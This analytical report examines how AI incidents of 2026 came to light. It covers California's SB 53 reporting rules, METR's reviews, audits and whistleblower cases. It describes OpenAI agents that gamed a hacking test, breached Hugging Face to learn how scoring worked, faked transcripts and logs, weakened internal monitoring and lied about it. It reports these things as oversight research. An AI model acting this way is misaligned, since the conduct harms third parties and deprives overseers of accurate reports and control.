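The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define for an AI model, and that in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, which investigated the incident on terms it had agreed with OpenAI, has since found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, as Pho (2026) describes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local. Given this finding, a company would struggle to argue that no deception took place.

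The next element excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably satisfies this element. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

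They consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass harm that SB 53 describes. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities also raise its potential to do harm. The Attorney General could answer that the element concerns what an incident demonstrates, so the damage it did is not decisive. SB 53 lists both an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control as catastrophic risks, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" for the world. On the facts available since August, this argument is at least as good as the opposing one. A cautious developer would have filed a report, which needs little more than a date and a short summary.

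The reporting deadline is also unclear because SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, its report would have been due by August 4. If the responders' findings on June 27 already counted as discovery of a reportable incident, the report would have been due by July 12, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems. A company with poor internal communication could therefore have more time to report.

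The two October cases fit the wording on deception better in one respect, because the agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring and one of them lied about it. Whether the cases demonstrate increased catastrophic risk is again debatable. If OpenAI reported them to Cal OES, the report was confidential.

Arnold and Llerena see a more basic flaw in the definition. A company must determine whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, before it owes a report, but it often can't tell without an investigation. They would instead require reports of events likely to change what officials or the public believe about AI risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in hacking or biology, and security failures. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later. This would cover many more events, and some of the reports would be trivial, but a short notice takes a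 company of this size very little effort.

### Did any other law require disclosure?

According to Merken and Scarcella, no US law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Several older laws apply to particular consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

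Breach-notification laws would do little in most of the 2026 cases. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen personal information on the Medicare portal, and the messages on the German wiki were public from the start. The laws may have applied to Hugging Face as a victim, since it said it would contact affected customers and partners directly as required. But a notice to people whose data was exposed need not explain what an AI model did or why its developer failed to stop it.

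### The August 10 hearing

State lawmakers held a hearing on the breach on August 10. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told them the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

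Snow's answer doesn't settle the legal question, because neither the Attorney General nor a court has to accept Cal OES's view. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report. OpenAI had been in touch with government authorities about the breach, according to KQED, so Cal OES may have known more than the public did. If it didn't, it was judging whether the agents had used deception without the evidence of faked logs, which had not yet come out.

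The spokesperson's reply is sensible as a general principle, since an AI company shouldn't have to report a stolen laptop to the state's emergency office. It is much less convincing when a frontier model carries out an attack by itself.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said it was no secret when the law passed that no frontier company met its thresholds for reporting an incident.

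State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, became more critical as more incidents came out. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, because it gave the state several ways to act. Nobody can test that claim, because SB 1047 never took effect, so no official or court had to interpret it. But one of the outside auditors it required might have asked what OpenAI had done about the alerts in June. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

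### OpenAI's proposed amendments

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had once opposed the law, and was the first major AI company to call for changes to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, sets out the main requests. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

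The narrow definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. If developers also had to report such incidents, the proposal would be a real improvement on SB 53 for the most serious cases, because an incident could qualify without anyone being hurt. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, as would Anthropic's three cases if the models reached confidential information. The Medicare breach probably would too, since the agent retrieved non-public files.

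But the definition would exclude the wiki episode, because anyone could edit the site. It would also exclude the visits to public pages of the SEC and the Census Bureau. The two October cases would be excluded because the agents weakened OpenAI's own monitoring and no third party was involved. OpenAI's definition therefore covers mainly incidents that an outsider has some chance of discovering, and leaves out those that happen entirely within a company. A definition that covered mainly the internal incidents would be more useful for informing the state.

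### What outsiders could find

When an agent reaches someone else's computer, it usually leaves a record that its developer does not control. Hugging Face had server logs, the researchers had the wiki's edit history, and Transluce had data from the open web. In each case, outsiders could establish that something had happened and largely work out who was responsible.

But a record is useful only if somebody looks at it. Services Australia had evidence on its own server for almost three months. The wiki's moderator saw thousands of strange edits in June, but the researchers identified their likely source only in late August. Even Hugging Face, an AI company that analyzed the attack with its own AI systems, needed OpenAI's help to confirm where it came from. A small company or a busy public agency may never notice, particularly if the agent doesn't take or break anything.

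OpenAI's agents had already left traces at Hugging Face in May, when some of them used access credentials that users had accidentally exposed and set up a small application on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later breach. The May activity became public through OpenAI's own report.

An event contained inside a company leaves no such record outside. The most important warning signs before July 8 were the message board, the June 27 alert and the decision to let the test continue. They existed only in OpenAI's systems and its employees' memories. The same is true of the October cases. KQED noted in July that other developers' failure to announce similar incidents did not mean they had had none. Meta, one of the companies it named, disclosed one soon afterwards.

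### What part employees played

There is no public evidence that an employee revealed the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach or the October cases without the company's approval. OpenAI staff did notice the early signs, and an employee who went to the authorities in June could have given them information that no outsider had. It is not known whether anyone did so confidentially. After the July announcement, according to Arnold and Llerena, employees of OpenAI and its competitors were among those who publicly asked what had gone wrong. Their questions helped focus attention on the right details, but they did not disclose facts.

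The wiki episode is the clearest case in which insiders may have added information. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident.

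Reuters does not identify these people, who could be current or former employees, contractors or outside advisers. They supplied only the account of how the company reacted, since the researchers had already found the agents' messages by searching the web. Visits recorded in the German wiki's server logs support the claim that some employees knew about the site, but the logs could not show whether investigators and lawyers in San Francisco argued. Reuters had the word of four unnamed people against a denial that they did, and only internal documents or sworn testimony could settle the matter.

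The Medicare case shows that even a company's internal timeline can become public without an employee disclosing it. Once OpenAI had to correspond with a government, a senator could ask for the correspondence. The public learned from it that OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. Information can come out this way only after the company has told the government something.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, learned more by investigating. He announced his inquiry after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI later admitted the more than 80 losses of control that his complaint cites. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by mid-October, according to Fortune. The two counts may use different definitions, but the difference suggests that dozens of incidents remain unpublished. The breach, which its victim noticed, led officials to incidents that no outsider could have seen. Without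 it, they would have had little reason to ask OpenAI about those incidents, and an employee would have been the most likely person to give them one.

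## What outside reviewers learned when given access

If a company lets outsiders examine its confidential files, question its staff and publish their conclusions, the public may not need an employee to disclose anything without permission. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has reviewed Anthropic's confidential risk reports several times since October 2025, and in the summer of 2026 it worked inside OpenAI's offices. These reviews show how much outsiders can learn and how much of that they can share.

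### Anthropic's private risk report

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its private risk report. The August 2026 edition covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release.

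Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on several claims, of which these matter most here:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect, and that affects a model's behavior generally, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment that remain.

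On October 20, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

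The risk can be low although the report is inadequate, because a model that can't do much damage is fairly safe even if nobody can show that it is well aligned. But the part of the argument that rests on limited capability will weaken soonest, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Once a model can act covertly, Anthropic will have to rely on its claims about alignment and safeguards, and METR found the evidence for those much less convincing.

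The private version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold the examples, but METR published its overall conclusion without revealing them.

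Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the private report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they had little way to tell whether Anthropic had also left anything out of that version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

### Earlier reviews

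METR started with a pilot, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. METR agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, judged the redactions against four criteria and asked more than two dozen questions. It thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. SB 53 does not assign any official or auditor to compare the public and unredacted versions.

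The May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to estimate such effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully.

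METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The absence of such reports is evidence only when people outside the company can use the model. For an internal model such as Model 2, a reviewer would depend much more on what Anthropic chose to provide.

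Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access for the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents running inside a developer without its authorization. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a statement lets readers know whether the missing material matters. But a company can decline to take part.

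### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain them between August 12 and October 29. The company could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

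Anthropic was less certain in its private risk report than in its public one about how much AI had sped up its research. It had written publicly that AI had sped up this work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

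Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it would be hard to call false, but readers could easily take it to mean 1.5 or less. An outsider with only the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

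Most of the METR staff involved concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they assumed task difficulty was distributed. METR therefore also relied on other evidence, some of it not public.

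Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

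METR's access also helped it interpret the productivity figures that companies volunteer. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because faster individual work doesn't mean that the company's models improve equally fast. The same caution applies to Anthropic's earlier statement that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive.

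The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since tried to obtain the unredacted assessment. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic declined, citing commercially sensitive information that could help other developers if it became public. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that Anthropic could have good reason not to publish the material and still show it to Parliament in confidence. Byrne has the better argument. The committee might leak the document, but it does not compete with Anthropic, which has already trusted METR with the same information.

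### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, into its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

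About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and roughly 700 of them later joined the attack. Some tasks in the hacking test were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flags", the data they had to submit as proof of a successful hack.

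The agents did not simply submit the flags, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built this check into the test, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it by replacing the software they were supposed to attack, altering their transcripts or interfering with the scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. It found small-scale faking in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

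Hugging Face could learn from its server logs what the agents did there, but not why. An OpenAI employee could have leaked the transcripts, but would have struggled to analyze more than a thousand very long ones alone. Reviewers with time, specialist knowledge and computing resources were better able to explain this breach than a whistleblower would have been.

Repeated access also made the findings more accurate. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data, and again after the team pointed out that its set of transcripts was incomplete. The team had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. That agent was one of the main organizers, so a report written after the first visit could have missed part of how the agents coordinated.

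OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents during training. The scope covered June 26 to July 13, including the June 27 alert, but nearly all the transcripts the team read came from July 7 or later. The team's questions were about the agents, and the team did not set out to explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert.

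Some limits would have remained even with a wider scope. The data was missing a small fraction of the agents' activity, and some of the transcripts were partly fake. There was also so much data that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. An employee with the same files would have faced the same problems.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The public therefore learned far more about the model's behavior from an invited reviewer than SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish.

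### Access by consent

In METR's recent reviews, the companies removed more when METR had wider access. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an obvious explanation is that wider access covers more commercially valuable information.

| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | Agents' messages and transcripts, and OpenAI staff's answers | Redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Some figures, and all but thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
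| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's private risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Private report, data on unreleased models, interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Needing a company's consent can also influence a reviewer who keeps full control of the conclusions. METR wrote that during the OpenAI investigation it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though METR stands by its substantive claims. Disclosing this makes those claims more credible, but the incentive exists whenever the company decides whether to invite the reviewer back.

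Anthropic later offered broader terms, announcing on October 15 that it had started giving six METR staff members company hardware, office space, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight and transparency.

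Standing access should make it easier for reviewers to know what to ask for, because someone who uses the company's systems every day may come across a test that no report mentions, whereas a reviewer who receives one report can question only what is in it. But the right to publish an analysis doesn't necessarily include the right to publish the evidence for it. METR had sole control of its conclusions in November too, and readers still couldn't check most of the evidence for them.

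Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this step in September and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit.

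Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access after a critical report, while a bank can't expel its supervisor. His doubts about METR's independence are also reasonable. METR called two of Anthropic's risk arguments inadequate within six months, which is evidence against the idea that it protects the company, but outsiders can't rule out that it would have been harsher without its ties to Anthropic.

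Reviewers can also test a company's systems instead of reading about them. In October, METR said that a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Such a test can reveal weaknesses that employees couldn't disclose because nobody at the company knew about them.

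A lapse at Anthropic shows that a review can miss a problem outside its scope. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats between its contractors and its models. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage reports during those eleven months, but had no particular reason to examine the biological filters for that work. The public learned of the lapse because Anthropic included it in the August risk report. If Anthropic had not disclosed it, an employee who worked on the filters could have done so without waiting for a reviewer to ask.

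### Access that companies cannot refuse

A regulator with subpoena powers can demand information without a company's consent. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

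Testimony is especially useful because investigators can ask follow-up questions about material they didn't know existed. But the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, so it may not pursue a dangerous test result that involves neither. It also generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. And companies can answer subpoenas narrowly, as California's Attorney General says OpenAI did when he subpoenaed it.

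Audits are a more regular form of access. The earliest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

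A company that ignores the accord breaks a public promise to the president, which may hurt a business that depends on federal contracts and goodwill. But the commitments are voluntary, so an auditor can't use them to force a company to hand over files.

Once Illinois begins requiring annual audits in 2028, it will be illegal for a developer to refuse access altogether. The state can penalize a company that skips the audit, but developers hire their own auditors, and it will be harder to detect when a company has chosen one for leniency.

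Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should do outside reviews. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the Attorney General certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defense in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enroll with a state agency from 2027 and letting people report auditors' misconduct to that agency. This could discourage lenient auditing, but it wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor. California considered imposing that requirement in SB 53 but removed it from the bill.

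### Which omissions could an auditor fill?

An auditor with a legal right to the files and the freedom to publish conclusions could at least partly address most of the five omissions.

| Omission | What an auditor could supply | What would probably remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted passages | Whether the hidden text changes the overall picture, and whether the stated reason for removing it is true | The text itself |
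| Filings that only regulators see | Whether a filing matches the company's own assessments | The contents of the filing |
| Internal models | What such a model can do and how it has behaved | A model or use that the company keeps out of the audit |
| Unpublished evaluation results | Whether the published results are representative | A test that nobody mentions and that isn't in the files the auditor sees |
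| Safety culture | How the company recorded its decisions, and what staff say in interviews | Concerns that staff don't want to raise with someone management invited |

Auditors would help most where companies redact material. METR has already shown that a reviewer can tell the public that hidden material makes a company's monitoring look worse, without revealing the material. An employee making the same claim might have to leak the document to be believed, which could expose a security weakness.

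Unpublished tests are harder for outside reviewers to find. In the imagined case of the two trials, an auditor with full access to the research files would probably find the two-week trial. An auditor who received only the documents listed in the framework would not find it, or have any reason to suspect it existed. Under current American law, the company largely sets the terms of access.

Safety culture is the hardest of the five for an outsider to judge. Staff may sincerely tell an interviewer that they feel free to raise concerns, but change their minds after someone raises one that would delay a launch. The people involved know how managers responded, but an auditor usually arrives months later and reads whatever those people wrote down. Six METR staff members working inside Anthropic might witness some of these disputes, but they can't attend every meeting.

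Auditors may still depend on employees to tell them where to look. An engineer who mentions the two-week trial to an auditor needs to disclose very little, because the auditor can request the results and assess them. If the company has told its staff to cooperate with the auditor, the disclosure may be authorized. The engineer also wouldn't have to decide alone whether the result is dangerous enough to report to the state.

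## What employees have disclosed, and the evidence on safety culture

Since 2024, current and former staff of AI developers have repeatedly disclosed information without their companies' approval. Most of these disclosures concern safety culture, and very few contain redacted text, confidential filings or test results. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from OpenAI. That may reflect the company's practices, but OpenAI also attracts more press attention than its rivals, and staff at other companies may have kept quiet.

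| Case | What came out | Omission it helped fill | Who else could have supplied it | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Departing OpenAI staff risked their equity if they refused a lifelong ban on criticism | Safety culture | A court or regulator that asked for the contracts | Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Staff felt that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns | Safety culture | Nobody, since these were the staff's own views | Six of the 13 signed anonymously |
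| Complaint to the SEC, July 2024 | OpenAI's agreements allegedly restricted contact with regulators | Safety culture | The SEC, by demanding the agreements | The complainants stayed anonymous |
| Safety executive's dismissal, January 2026 | She had objected to a product launch | Safety culture | Colleagues who knew of the objection | OpenAI dismissed her for alleged discrimination, which she denies |
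| Three researchers' letter, October 2026 | The reasons OpenAI gave them for their dismissal, and some details of internal safety work | Safety culture; to a small extent, unpublished evaluation results | OpenAI, and METR in part | OpenAI had already dismissed them |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

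Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

Any court or regulator could have obtained these contracts by asking, but none had an obvious reason to ask until employees revealed that the contracts existed. Former employees who had signed one could not even explain why they were silent, so the lack of public complaints before 2024 is weak evidence that staff had none.

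### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024, and VentureBeat reproduced it in full. The signatories argue that AI companies hold important information about the risks of their models and have only weak duties to share it. They write that until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, which is a weaker claim than that only employees can.

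They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also wanted companies to accept that staff might go public if other channels failed.

The letter contained no test results, incidents or internal documents. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed what the signatories had left out. One innocent explanation is that confidentiality agreements still bound them, so they could have been sued for publishing specific findings. But the lack of specifics left readers with little to judge except the signatories' credentials.

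In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to the rewards the government pays some whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

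The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public doesn't know what it did with the complaint. U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict non-retaliation policies it required of its suppliers. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the insiders' warnings in another letter to Altman.

### Claims about resources and security

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. According to Fung, in *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*, Leike said that the company had underinvested in safety and that tensions with its leaders had "reached a breaking point". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received it. Developers don't publish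 how they divide computing power between teams, so the public couldn't have checked whether OpenAI kept its promise, though an auditor with access to the company's allocation records could have.

Employees also revealed a security breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the public, according to a July 2024 New York Times report that relied on two people familiar with the incident. Perhaps no one outside the company except the hacker knew about the breach, so employees came closer here than in most cases to being the only source.

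In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent its board a memo about weak security. He says OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with outside researchers, and that he had checked it for sensitive material first. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that readers had only Aschenbrenner's side and could not know what it left out. Two and a half years later, OpenAI again dismissed safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

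### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a risky product, an "adult mode", and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection for whistleblowers, describe the case as part of a pattern.

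The timing fits her account, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's, since someone can raise a valid concern and also mistreat a colleague. A company would normally keep the evidence for a discrimination finding private, partly to protect the person who complained, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. They did learn that a senior employee had opposed the launch. No frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the objection, because it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

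### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the Wall Street Journal first reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

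OpenAI says a "thorough investigation" found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader strongly endorsed the recommendations the three had made on leaving and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

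The researchers gave their account in social media posts and in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each described a different reason for dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
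- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI models monitorable. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

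All three deny being the source of a September 1 article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor GPT-6 Astra. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The two sides' accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. In its response to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. But it told NPR that the violations "went beyond" work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the problem. The two sides mainly disagree about whether clear rules existed at the time. The written policies from August and September could largely settle that, but neither side has published them.

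Several other facts are still unknown:

- what information each researcher shared, and with whom
- whether OpenAI has dismissed staff outside its safety teams for similar conduct
- who spoke to The Information
- whether there is anything behind a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them.

METR could probably say what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

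OpenAI has good reasons to enforce confidentiality and may be unable to publish details about former employees. It could still have privately given the researchers written reasons for their dismissals. If Korbak is right that it did not, that counts against the company, though it doesn't show that the dismissals were retaliation.

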